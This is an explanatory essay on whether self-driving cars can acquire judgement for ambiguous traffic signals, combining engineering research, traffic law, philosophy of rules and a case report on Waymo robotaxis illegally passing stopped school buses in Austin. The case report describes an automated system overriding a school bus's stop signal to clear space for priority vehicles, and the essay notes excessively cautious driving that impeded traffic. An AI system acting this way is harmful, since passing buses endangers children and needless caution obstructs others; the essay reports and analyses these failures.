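# Can self-driving cars learn judgement for ambiguous traffic signs and signals?

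## How a self-driving car reads signs and signals, and what makes them ambiguous

A self-driving car uses sensors, software and maps to drive without a human driver. Several companies run such cars as taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). On most of those miles, the signs and signals were presumably clear. The hard cases are those in which an officer beckons cars through a red light, a power cut leaves the traffic lights dark, or a row of cones leads across a painted line. Human drivers mostly handle these with common sense (everyday background knowledge of how people, objects and institutions behave) and practical judgement (the ability to decide which rule matters in a given situation, when to depart from one and when to admit doubt). It is an open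 question whether a system built from examples and rules can acquire either.

A traffic signal, in the broad sense, is anything that directs a driver, such as a light, a sign, a painted line, a cone, the stop arm of a school bus or a person in the road. A signal is ambiguous when its appearance alone does not show what it means, whether it is valid or who it applies to. Signals conflict when two or more apply at once and require incompatible actions.

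Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, using a standard from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes but a person remains the driver. According to *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), from California's transportation department (Caltrans), Level 4 software performs the whole driving task even if a person ignores a request to step in, but only within set limits of place and conditions. Robotaxis are Level 4 systems, the kind that "self-driving system" properly refers to. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the role each party has by design, not by how well that party performs it.

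A Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel needs a fallback for when it cannot continue. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotaxi incidents, describes two. The first is the minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. To reach it, the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights. The second is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere supplies information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. SAE defines remote driving, in which the distant person steers, as a separate function, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. Stopping can also cause problems, especially for ambulances stuck behind the car.

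### One traffic light, from camera to steering

Suppose a car approaches a junction where one light shows a red left arrow and another shows green. The car's route goes straight on.

A self-driving car must first detect the lights, which means finding them in the image. It relies mainly on cameras for this, because lights, signs and road markings are small, depend on colour and carry symbols, as Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar mostly add geometry. A traffic sign 200 metres away fills about 10 by 10 pixels, according to Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, and a car at motorway speed covers that distance in under seven seconds. These researchers, at the chipmaker Qualcomm, added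 lidar to the camera partly because a sign's reflective face returns a strong laser echo and its bare back does not. Their pipeline missed 0.49% of signs over more than 2,500 hours of driving data. That rate does not apply to bad conditions, since their tracker found only 74% of signs on a subset chosen for heavy traffic, obstructed views and fast changes of angle.

Next, the software classifies each light by colour and arrow, and each sign by type. In the example, it has now identified a red left arrow and a green light.

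A person or a program must match each light to a lane and a manoeuvre to determine whether it applies to this car, and much of the trouble starts here. One common representation is a table with a row for each lane, a column for each signal, and a 1 wherever the signal governs the lane. A detailed map can supply many of the entries in advance, and Waymo treats its maps as another input alongside the sensors.

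In *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models match traffic lights to manoeuvres without a map, using 5,147 images from the front camera. For each image, a model had to label going straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn as "go" or "stop". Their own model, trained for the task, wrongly labelled 13.7% of forbidden manoeuvres "go" and 4.2% of permitted ones "stop". Two rival methods, which first reconstruct the lanes and then attach lights to them, labelled more than half of the forbidden manoeuvres "go". These are not a robotaxi's error rates, because a robotaxi has video, several cameras and usually a map. But the errors are still rather striking, because the researchers had removed severely ambiguous scenes from the test.

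Lazar and colleagues checked which detected signs were relevant to the car. The pipeline misses almost no signs in ordinary driving, but only 64% of the signs that their better method marked as relevant really were.

The prediction software then estimates where other cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go in the next few seconds, including whether an oncoming car in the turning lane might cut across. After that, the planner chooses a path and a speed, in this case straight on without braking, and the control software turns them into movements of the steering, brakes and motor.

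### Which steps engineers write and which the model learns

Nearly all systems learn detection, classification and prediction. People label images or record traffic, and training adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit those examples. Some systems also learn matching, while others use hand-written rules. Qualcomm's relevance test was a geometric rule that counted a sign as relevant if it stood within five metres of a lane and inside an area drawn around the lanes. The 64% result therefore applies to a hand-written rule, and a learned matcher might do better.

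Rules can also set priorities when several signals compete. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues, 2025) ranks the signs in view in a fixed order: stop, then give way, then speed limits from lowest to highest. The software turns the result into a short sentence for the language model that drives the car. The order is easy to inspect, but it doesn't include a police officer directing traffic.

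The basic method for teaching a model to choose a path is imitation learning, in which engineers train it on recordings of human driving to reproduce what the driver did in each situation. The weakness here is that a recording shows the driver's action but not the reason for it. If the driver crossed on red because an officer waved, the model has to work out that the wave was what mattered in the scene, and it may have very few such recordings to learn from. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes adding reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties for the results.

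End-to-end models merge these steps into a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, with no hand-written table of lanes and lights in between. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such models, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Waymo is describing its competitors here, and its own system differs from theirs less than the claim suggests. It has replaced many small modules with a few large models, which it trains jointly. It keeps a readable layer of objects and road features in the middle, and a separate checker at the end that tests each proposed path against physics and traffic law. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, describes one part of Waymo's system as very close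 to what Tesla and Wayve describe, with a fast object-tracking module beside it.

That part is a vision-language model, an AI model that is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a scene. A vision-language-action model also outputs a driving path or command. Waymo uses a vision-language model for scenes outside the usual training data, but says such models are too slow and too weak on spatial detail to control the car themselves. They supply hints to the faster part instead.

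Merging the steps leaves the matching problem inside the network, where it is hard to tell whether it has been solved. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Bosch (2026) point out that lights and signs appear in over 55% of the scenes in three standard benchmarks, yet end-to-end research had concentrated on vehicles and pedestrians. When they trained an existing planner to locate lights and signs as an extra task, its average distance from the path a human had driven fell from 0.72 to 0.63 metres, so the planner had not been using all the useful information available. However, this result measures only closeness to a recorded path, and a car can stay quite close to that path and still run a light.

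### Six kinds of difficulty

Signals go wrong in different ways, and what helps with one often does nothing for another.

1. The signal is hard to see. A parked lorry covers three quarters of a no-entry sign. Lazar and colleagues trained a classifier to grade how much of a sign is hidden, and it recognised only 36% of the signs in the 75% grade. Human labellers find that grade hard to settle too.

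2. It is unclear whom the signal addresses. The research organisation Fraunhofer, in *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do*, gives the example of a 50 mph sign that stands between a motorway and its exit lane. Drivers on the motorway gather from the context that it applies to the exit only. The camera has a perfect view of it, so a better camera is no help.

3. The signal is missing or dark. After a power cut the camera finds a traffic light with no colour. In the benchmark by Zou and colleagues, a manoeuvre with no light of its own gets the label "none" and counts as permitted. That is reasonable for an ordinary right turn and would be dangerous at a dead light. The software needs to register that a working light belongs there, which a map can supply. Robotaxis have stopped in the road during a real power cut.

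4. Another signal contradicts it. At roadworks the old lane lines run straight ahead while the cones lead left. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) contains a warning that half-removed markings, and the scars they leave in the surface, can put an automated car in the wrong position.

5. A person overrides it. After a crash an officer sends traffic along a lane that it may not normally use. Every sign and line in view is valid on its face, and for the moment none of them counts.

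6. Its meaning depends on knowledge that nobody has written on it. A slide in a talk by Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, puts this question to a vision-language model: it is Wednesday at 4 pm, so may I park here? The answer depends on the day and the hour, which no camera can read off the sign. A sign that applies "on school days" requires the school calendar as well.

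In a Waymo example that goes beyond signs, a vehicle is on fire ahead. The lane beside it is clear and nothing prohibits passing, but a sensible driver would still turn round.

According to the Caltrans manual, driving automation has "a limited ability to interpolate across gaps" in the cues that signals give. Its examples include flaggers, the people who direct traffic at roadworks. The manual is based on a 2023 federal edition and covers driver-assistance products as well as robotaxis, so it is weak evidence about the newest systems. Interpolating across gaps is still a good description of the task, and it is what the driver on the motorway does with the exit sign.

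### Which signal wins

Road law resolves some conflicts between signals, signs and rules. The main international treaty is the *Convention on Road Traffic* (Vienna, 1968). Under Article 6, instructions from an authorised official directing traffic take precedence over lights, signs, markings and every other traffic rule. Under Article 5, a traffic light takes precedence over a sign that regulates priority, such as a give-way sign, and lights, signs and markings all take precedence over the general rules of the road.

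New York law also puts officers first. Section 1110, as printed in New York State Senate's *Obedience to and required traffic-control devices*, requires everyone to obey an official device "applicable to him" unless a traffic or police officer directs otherwise. The order of lights and signs is less fixed. Under the next section, New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signal indications*, a green light permits a turn unless a sign at that place prohibits it. This does not contradict the Convention, which ranks lights above priority signs only, but a programmer who ranked lights above all signs would get the rule wrong.

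Articles 5 and 6 only partly support a ranking of officers first, then temporary devices, lights, signs and markings. They give cones and temporary signs no rank of their own, and they do not rank signs against markings. The Caltrans manual advises road agencies to remove outdated lane lines as soon as they can. Until then, the driver has to work out that the cones are newer than the lines.

The larger gaps concern facts, because a ranking is useful only after somebody has established that the person in the road is an authorised official, that a sign applies to this lane, and that the sign is still valid. On this last point, New York law relies on human eyesight. The fuller text on Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1110* rules out enforcement where a required sign is out of position or not legible to "an ordinarily observant person". A car's sensors may not match that standard,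 since lidar may detect a sign that no driver would have noticed and a camera may miss one that any driver would have read.

Gestures are defined even more loosely. The Convention only recommends that national laws give officials' gestures fixed meanings, and it lists three gestures: an arm raised upright, arms stretched out sideways, and a swinging red light. All three mean "stop" for at least some of the traffic, and none means "go".

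### An officer waves a car through a red light

A robotaxi waits at a red light. A woman in a dark jacket stands in the middle of the junction, faces the car and sweeps her arm across her body twice.

Detection finds the light and the woman, and classification labels them "red" and "person, arm moving". The map links the light to the car's lane. Software that does nothing more will keep the car stopped, which would usually be right.

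To move off correctly, the system must also conclude that the woman sweeping her arm is an official rather than someone hailing a taxi, that she is directing traffic, that her gesture is meant for this lane rather than the one beside it, and that it means "come". A single image may not support any of these conclusions. Some of the best evidence is elsewhere in the scene, where the cars on the cross street are standing still despite a green light and a police car is parked across one exit. A person puts these clues together in about a second without noticing the effort.

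The legal ranking applies only after that, and it is the easy part because it takes one line of code. Taken literally, though, Article 6 places an officer's wave above all traffic regulations, including the Article 7 duty not to endanger people. A competent driver treats the wave as overriding only the red light and still checks the crossing for pedestrians.

The exception also has to reach every part of the system that enforces the rule. If the final checker treats "never cross on red" as absolute, it will block the correct path even when every earlier stage has worked. If engineers loosen the checker, a misread arm signal can send the car into cross traffic. For this reason, Tandon and colleagues argue that the system should pass uncertainty about who has authority to the planning stage, where the software can weigh it. A detector that outputs only "officer: yes" leaves that uncertainty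 out.

### What judgement looks like from outside

An observer at the kerb could score three effects that judgement has on driving, although nobody can observe judgement directly in a driver or a program.

One sign of judgement is acting correctly when familiar features appear in new combinations. A system may have encountered officers, unlit traffic lights and cones many times each, but never all three together. Recordings cannot cover every combination, because just twenty yes-or-no features of a junction allow 2²⁰, or over a million. Most will never occur, but enough do to form what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are individually rare but collectively common. A system that can handle combinations missing from its training data has learned something about how officers, lights and cones work, rather than only memorising junctions.

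Another part of judgement is doubting in the right places. In the study by Zou and colleagues, one general-purpose model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, made a false go in only 1.3% of forbidden cases, by far the lowest rate in the test. But it also made a false stop in 48.8% of permitted cases, and in no image did it get all four manoeuvres fully right. A car that stopped this often would get stuck at green lights, so a low false-go rate alone doesn't show good judgement. The car's doubt should rise when the woman in the junction has no uniform and fall when the cross traffic has stopped for her. It should also lead to a proportionate response, such as creeping forward, calling remote assistance or, when nothing better is available, stopping.

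The last is revising a reading when the facts change. When the officer lowers her arm and walks to the kerb, the red light applies again, although it looks the same as before. A system that processes each image separately can lose track of the officer whenever a bus passes in front of her. A system that keeps to its first reading will drive through the red light after she has gone.

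## Philosophical and legal arguments about rules and judgement

It is easy to write a rule that a police officer's signals override a red light, but harder to decide whether a woman in a dark jacket is an officer. An engineer would naturally define an officer as a person in uniform who stands in the road and signals to traffic, but the software then needs rules for what counts as a uniform and which arm movements are signals. Several philosophers have argued that this process never ends, because no set of rules can determine how it should itself be applied. If they are right, a self-driving car needs something besides more rules.

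### A rule for applying rules

In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant defines judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argues that logic cannot supply instructions for this, because the instructions would themselves be rules that take judgement to apply, and further instructions would only repeat the problem. He concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor, for example, may know the rules of pathology well enough to lecture on them and still not see that one of them applies to his patient.

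Kant says that such a doctor may lack the natural gift, or may have had too little training through examples and actual practice. The regress shows that rules are not enough on their own, but it does not favour either explanation. The idea that the missing part is inborn is a separate claim about people, which Kant mostly asserts without argument. The difference matters here because a self-driving car can have an enormous amount of practice. Kant is also wary of examples, however. He writes that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that they accustom people to using rules as formulas rather than as principles.

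In software, the regress stops because the program needs no further rule to run. If a classifier gives the woman a score of 0.83 for "officer" and the threshold is 0.80, the car treats her as an officer. But nothing in the program makes 0.80 the right threshold for this junction on this evening. Kant's argument is therefore a reason to expect that a car can follow every instruction correctly and still be wrong about the case, but not a reason to expect it to freeze.

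Ludwig Wittgenstein uses a road sign to make a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A walker cannot work out from a signpost alone whether to go the way its finger points or the opposite way. Adding more signposts does not help, since the walker has to interpret those too. His best-known example is a pupil learning to add two. The pupil passes exercises and tests up to 1000, then writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The rule "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000" fits all the exercises he was given. Engineers see the same failure when a model fits its training data perfectly but then extends the pattern in a way nobody intended.

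Wittgenstein still thinks rules can be useful. He says a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes doesn't, and he treats this as a matter of fact rather than philosophy. People can follow a signpost without interpreting it because they have learned to react to signposts in a certain way, among other people who regularly use them that way. The learning he describes is quite close to machine learning with feedback, since the teacher demonstrates, the pupil copies, and the teacher shows agreement or rejection. It is harder to give a machine the shared custom. Wittgenstein imagines someone who, when another person points, naturally looks back along the line from fingertip to wrist. This reaction is wrong because everybody else looks in the direction of the fingertip, and a car that reads an officer's wave differently from everyone else is wrong for the same reason.

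### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. Logic cannot settle the debatable cases, because someone must first decide whether the word covers them.

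In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that legislators cannot write a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. Legislators who ban vehicles from a park, for example, will not have weighed a child's fun against the quiet of the park until a child turns up with an electric toy car.

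More driving data reduces the ignorance but does much less to settle the undecided aims. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich considers a pedestrian crossing. A car that travels faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs out at the last second, so somebody has to choose how much safety to give up for speed. Copying human drivers is a poor way to make that choice. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars drove past black pedestrians waiting to cross as past white ones. He also writes that "algorithms become policy", because an engineer's choice applies to a whole fleet at once.

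Hart calls the opposite mistake formalism, which means fixing a word's meaning once and applying it whatever the consequences. This makes the law predictable, but it means settling future cases "in the dark". A final checker that enforces "never cross on red" without exception is formalism in software. Hart also saw that plain rules work for some questions, such as which side of the road to drive on, where the choice doesn't matter as long as everyone can easily identify the correct side. Much of traffic law is like this, which is presumably why self-driving cars get as far as they do.

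Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart with the example of a truck in perfect working order that somebody wants to put in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it should belong to Hart's core of clear cases. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller nevertheless doubted anyone could tell whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for. The officer at the junction presents the same kind of problem, because the light is clearly red and better detection of red lights would not help. Hart's penumbra describes ambiguous signals well, but a conflict between clear signals is more like Fuller's truck.

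Neither argument shows that the law has to work this way. Hart thought legal rules always remain open to exceptions that nobody has listed. Schauer (2011) argues in *On the Open Texture of Law* that Hart was mistaken and that this openness is not a necessary feature of law. If Schauer is right, a state could require automated cars to obey a red light unless one of six listed exceptions applies, but it would have to accept queues when a situation called for an exception that wasn't on the list.

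### Learning to change gear

The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, a mathematician and a philosopher, based their argument on how people acquire skills. Their report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), took its examples from languages, chess and flying. A later version, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004), includes driving a car among its examples.

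A novice driver learns rules based on things anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. Following this rule on a hill or with a heavy load makes the car stall. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine and changes up when it sounds like it is racing. No list of features captures that sound, so the learner has to hear a few examples.

With more experience, the learner notices too much, and becomes competent by choosing what to attend to. On a curved motorway exit, he thinks about speed rather than gears, then decides whether to ease off or brake. Nobody can give him a full list of situations to prepare for, because there are too many to name. A proficient driver immediately feels that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to work out what to do. An expert lifts his foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without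 having to work it out.

Dreyfus thinks that learners get beyond competence only if they take responsibility for their choices and feel elation or remorse at the results, instead of keeping to the safety of rules.

Most of the evidence consists of performers' descriptions of their own experience, but there is also an experiment with the chess master Julio Kaplan. He had to add numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Skilled play evidently doesn't require much conscious calculation, but the brain may still use rules, since people may apply rules without being aware of them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus admitted in 1980 that no argument in principle excludes stored rules, though they saw "not a shred of experimental evidence" for them.

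Dreyfus accepts that experts go back to calculating when a situation is unfamiliar, which is a bigger problem for applying the theory to ambiguous signals. Few drivers have met an officer, a dark traffic light and a row of cones together often enough to respond by instinct, so the intuition he describes is least available when signals are ambiguous.

### Dutch traffic law as a test case

Rules ought to work well in traffic law, which is fairly short, changes slowly and has to be concrete because drivers have no time to reason from first principles. Dutch law states how to resolve many conflicts between its rules. Temporary signs take precedence over permanent ones, a point that Articles 5 and 6 of the Vienna Convention leave open. If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts. An officer's order to stop in the middle of a junction overrides the ban on blocking junctions. In one case the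 text gave no answer, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a driver who is pulling out, reversing or changing lanes must give way regardless of the other priority rules.

A program can store the duty to keep right, an exception for motorway traffic jams and a stronger exception for an officer's instruction, and work out which one applies. Vague terms are harder to program. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", and they must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, is the hardest. It acts as an unstated exception to the more specific rules, and nobody can list in advance everything that falls under it. A program can use logic to apply the exceptions its engineers wrote, but logic gives it no way to notice when a situation calls for a new one.

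Excessive caution can be unlawful too. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. In the Netherlands, driving this way would have violated Article 5.

Designers who want a law-abiding car can choose among three approaches, or mix them:

- They can constrain the car so that it cannot break the law, and verify this before release. This works only as far as they can predict what the car will encounter.
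- They can give the car an explicit model of the law and let it reason on the road. The car then has to interpret the vague terms itself, and Dutch court decisions on accidents are too few and too varied to teach it how.
- They can train the car on many situations and test the result, which means giving up any guarantee. In a sufficiently open environment, this may amount to solving the whole problem of common sense.

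Written law is still necessary when cars learn by training, because testers need a precise statement of what the law requires to mark the car's driving. One modest remedy is for government and industry to replace a vague term with an agreed standard, which could be how hard a car must be able to brake before stopping at a yellow light counts as reasonable. It is hard to imagine a similar numerical standard for Article 5.

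### What a trained network changes

Kant, Wittgenstein and Hart argued against the picture of a reasoner who looks up a rule and then applies it. A trained neural network does not look anything up, but multiplies many numbers to produce its output. Multiplication also follows rules, but Wittgenstein distinguishes being causally determined from being logically determined, and the arithmetic determines the network's output in the causal sense. It describes how the network works, much as physiology describes how a driver's arm works, and nobody has to interpret it. The regress of needing rules to apply rules therefore does not apply to the network, though it still applies to parts of the car, such as the separate checker in Waymo's system.

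People learn from a finite number of examples too. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy might wonder whether he must use the same hand, move at the same speed or put the hat under the seat. He works out what matters because he has common sense and knows what sort of thing adults consider important. A finite number of examples therefore does not in itself prevent learning, but a lot depends on what the learner already knows.

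Adults depend on this background as well. Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite an experiment in which 24 people had to pick the items that could show whether a rule had been broken. Only 7 succeeded when the rule concerned arbitrary symbols, but 22 succeeded when a logically identical rule concerned sealed letters and stamps. A learner driver has spent years among people who wave, point and hail taxis, experience that a network trained only on driving recordings lacks. Philosophical argument can't settle whether the broader training of a vision-language model is a good substitute.

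A stronger reply is that the regress favours training. If a rule cannot settle how it should be applied, something other than a rule must do so. The critics themselves propose practice (Kant), trained reaction within a custom (Wittgenstein) and a vast store of situations, each distinguished from the others (Dreyfus). An engineer could read this last proposal as a rough specification for a neural network. None of these arguments shows that only humans can have such a practice.

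The custom remains a difficulty, though perhaps a practical one. A human learner who misreads an officer's wave is shouted at and does better the same day, whereas a robotaxi improves only if somebody records the mistake, recognises it as one and adds it to the training data.

### Calculation and commitment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, did not think that better training would be enough. His summary in University of Copenhagen's *Reckoning and Judgment* distinguishes "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which he defines as dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. Reckoning covers both older AI, which follows written rules, and newer AI, which uses trained networks, so replacing rules with a network does not meet his objection. A larger computer would not meet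 it either. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of his 2019 book, Smith thinks the obstacle lies in how algorithms engage with the world.

On this view, a car that scores the woman at 0.83 for "officer" has only a number, whereas a human driver takes their impression of her to be about a real person, who either is or isn't an officer, and knows that a cyclist may die if that impression is wrong.

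Smith and Dreyfus are usually on the same side, but their accounts of judgement conflict. Smith considers judgement dispassionate and deliberative, while Dreyfus thinks experts develop it through joy and remorse and then normally act without deliberating. They can't both be describing the one thing that machines lack, though both think the outcome has to matter to whoever is deciding.

In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) objects that Smith's conception is highly idealised. She argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but that its implications for when and how to use AI are less clear. This seems right for driving, since plenty of licensed drivers get through a junction with very little ethical deliberation. If commitment to the world changes how a car drives, for example by making it keep checking whether the woman is still directing traffic,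 observers can look for that behaviour and engineers can try to produce it. If it has no observable effect, a car's lack of it gives no reason to expect a crash, though that lack may still affect who should answer for one.

### Two predictions about driving

The two positions lead to different expectations about self-driving cars. Those who doubt that rules and examples can add up to judgement should expect each added rule to bring new failures. Suppose engineers add the rule "stop for anyone in a high-visibility jacket who is holding a stop sign". The car now also stops for a road worker who is carrying the sign back to his van. If they add "only if the sign faces the car", the car still stops when the worker happens to turn the sign towards it. On this view, each patch fixes the case that prompted it, but errors on conflicts that nobody has patched stay about as common as before. A trained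 model should fail like Wittgenstein's pupil, with excellent results on the kinds of cases its examples cover and confident mistakes on others.

Those who think a machine can learn the practice of interpreting traffic signs and signals should expect its error rate on unseen conflicts between them to fall with more training. This should hold even for combinations absent from the training data, such as an officer, an unlit traffic light and cones together.

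To compare the predictions fairly, researchers would have to keep whole types of conflict out of the training data, train the same model on increasing amounts of the rest, and measure its errors on the withheld types. A fall in crashes per mile would not show which prediction was right, because patches to common situations could produce it. Nor would one absurd mistake by a robotaxi, since a falling error rate can still be well above zero. The error rate might also fall for a while and then level off, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had levelled off below human drivers' error rate on the same conflicts.

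## Case report: robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Between 19 August and 14 November 2025, Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, 19 times, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Cameras on the buses filmed every case. Two federal agencies then looked into the violations, so the public record is unusually full. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can press a manufacturer to issue a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents and dangerous incidents and makes non-binding recommendations.

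An American school bus has flashing red lights and at least one stop arm, a folding stop sign that swings out from its side while children get on or off. Drivers at an ordinary stop sign can go once they have stopped and looked, but Texas law requires them to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while it shows its signals. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, complained in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all.

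### Moving out of the bus's way

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software recall is a formal notice to the regulator that software has a safety defect, which is usually fixed with an update.

Waymo's software has a courtesy feature that keeps its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This is sensible in ordinary traffic. But when a car had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove the car past the bus and its extended arm to clear the way.

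The courtesy feature existed before the fault. Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of its cars in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software began to classify the car as being in the way during encounters with school buses. The change to the prediction step therefore altered how the car responded to a signal it had already recognised.

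When the vehicle that supposedly needed room was the school bus itself, the car faced no real conflict, because a bus with its stop arm out is standing still on purpose and its driver wants other traffic to wait. The software weighed the bus's stop signal against a need to make room that it had wrongly predicted. If the priority vehicle was a city bus stuck behind the robotaxi, the robotaxi was in the way, but Texas law still required it to stay stopped.

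### From the first event to the recall

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus's arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation.

A better-known incident happened in Atlanta on the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a robotaxi that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing children who were getting off, the bar that swings out from the front bumper, and the stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the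 car kept a safe distance from the children. This failure differs from the one in the recall because a car that cannot see a signal has a perception problem, which no ranking of duties would fix.

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. The agency knew of one incident, from a media report, but thought earlier ones very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The Austin school district had meanwhile reviewed its own bus footage because of the news from Atlanta. A district police officer says in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing.

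In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing extended stop arms more often, and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus that is showing its signals. The release also changed how the cars behave around school buses in other ways, which Waymo did not specify.

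On 5 November Waymo wrote to the school district that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They now counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

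The five late violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the letter suggests, because some or all of those cars may still have been running the old software. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new version. The late violations are better evidence that Waymo had reassured the district too early.

Four days after the letter, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped service at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The company announced the recall on 5 December and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. All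 of them already had the update, so the recall did not change how they drove. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations tied to the behaviour, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

### The violations after the fix

On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received its update, another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. A district official says in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* that the bus had been showing its red lights for nearly a minute. The car therefore lacked even the partial excuse of arriving just as the stop arm swung out.

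Hafezizadeh then offered Waymo the use of a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. He told School Transportation News that the district recorded two or three more violations afterwards. By mid-January 2026, the district's total was 24.

A Waymo spokesperson described the session to The Independent as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Waymo would have had little reason to collect light patterns if it believed its only problem was misplaced courtesy. This suggests that by December it was also working on whether its cars could tell when a bus's lights were active.

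### A wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The most closely examined incident, on 12 January 2026, centred on that question. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it, partly from the bus's cameras. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with nothing dividing the two directions. It was light and clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

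An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the reply came, a fourth car went by in the lane next to the Waymo. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody crashed.

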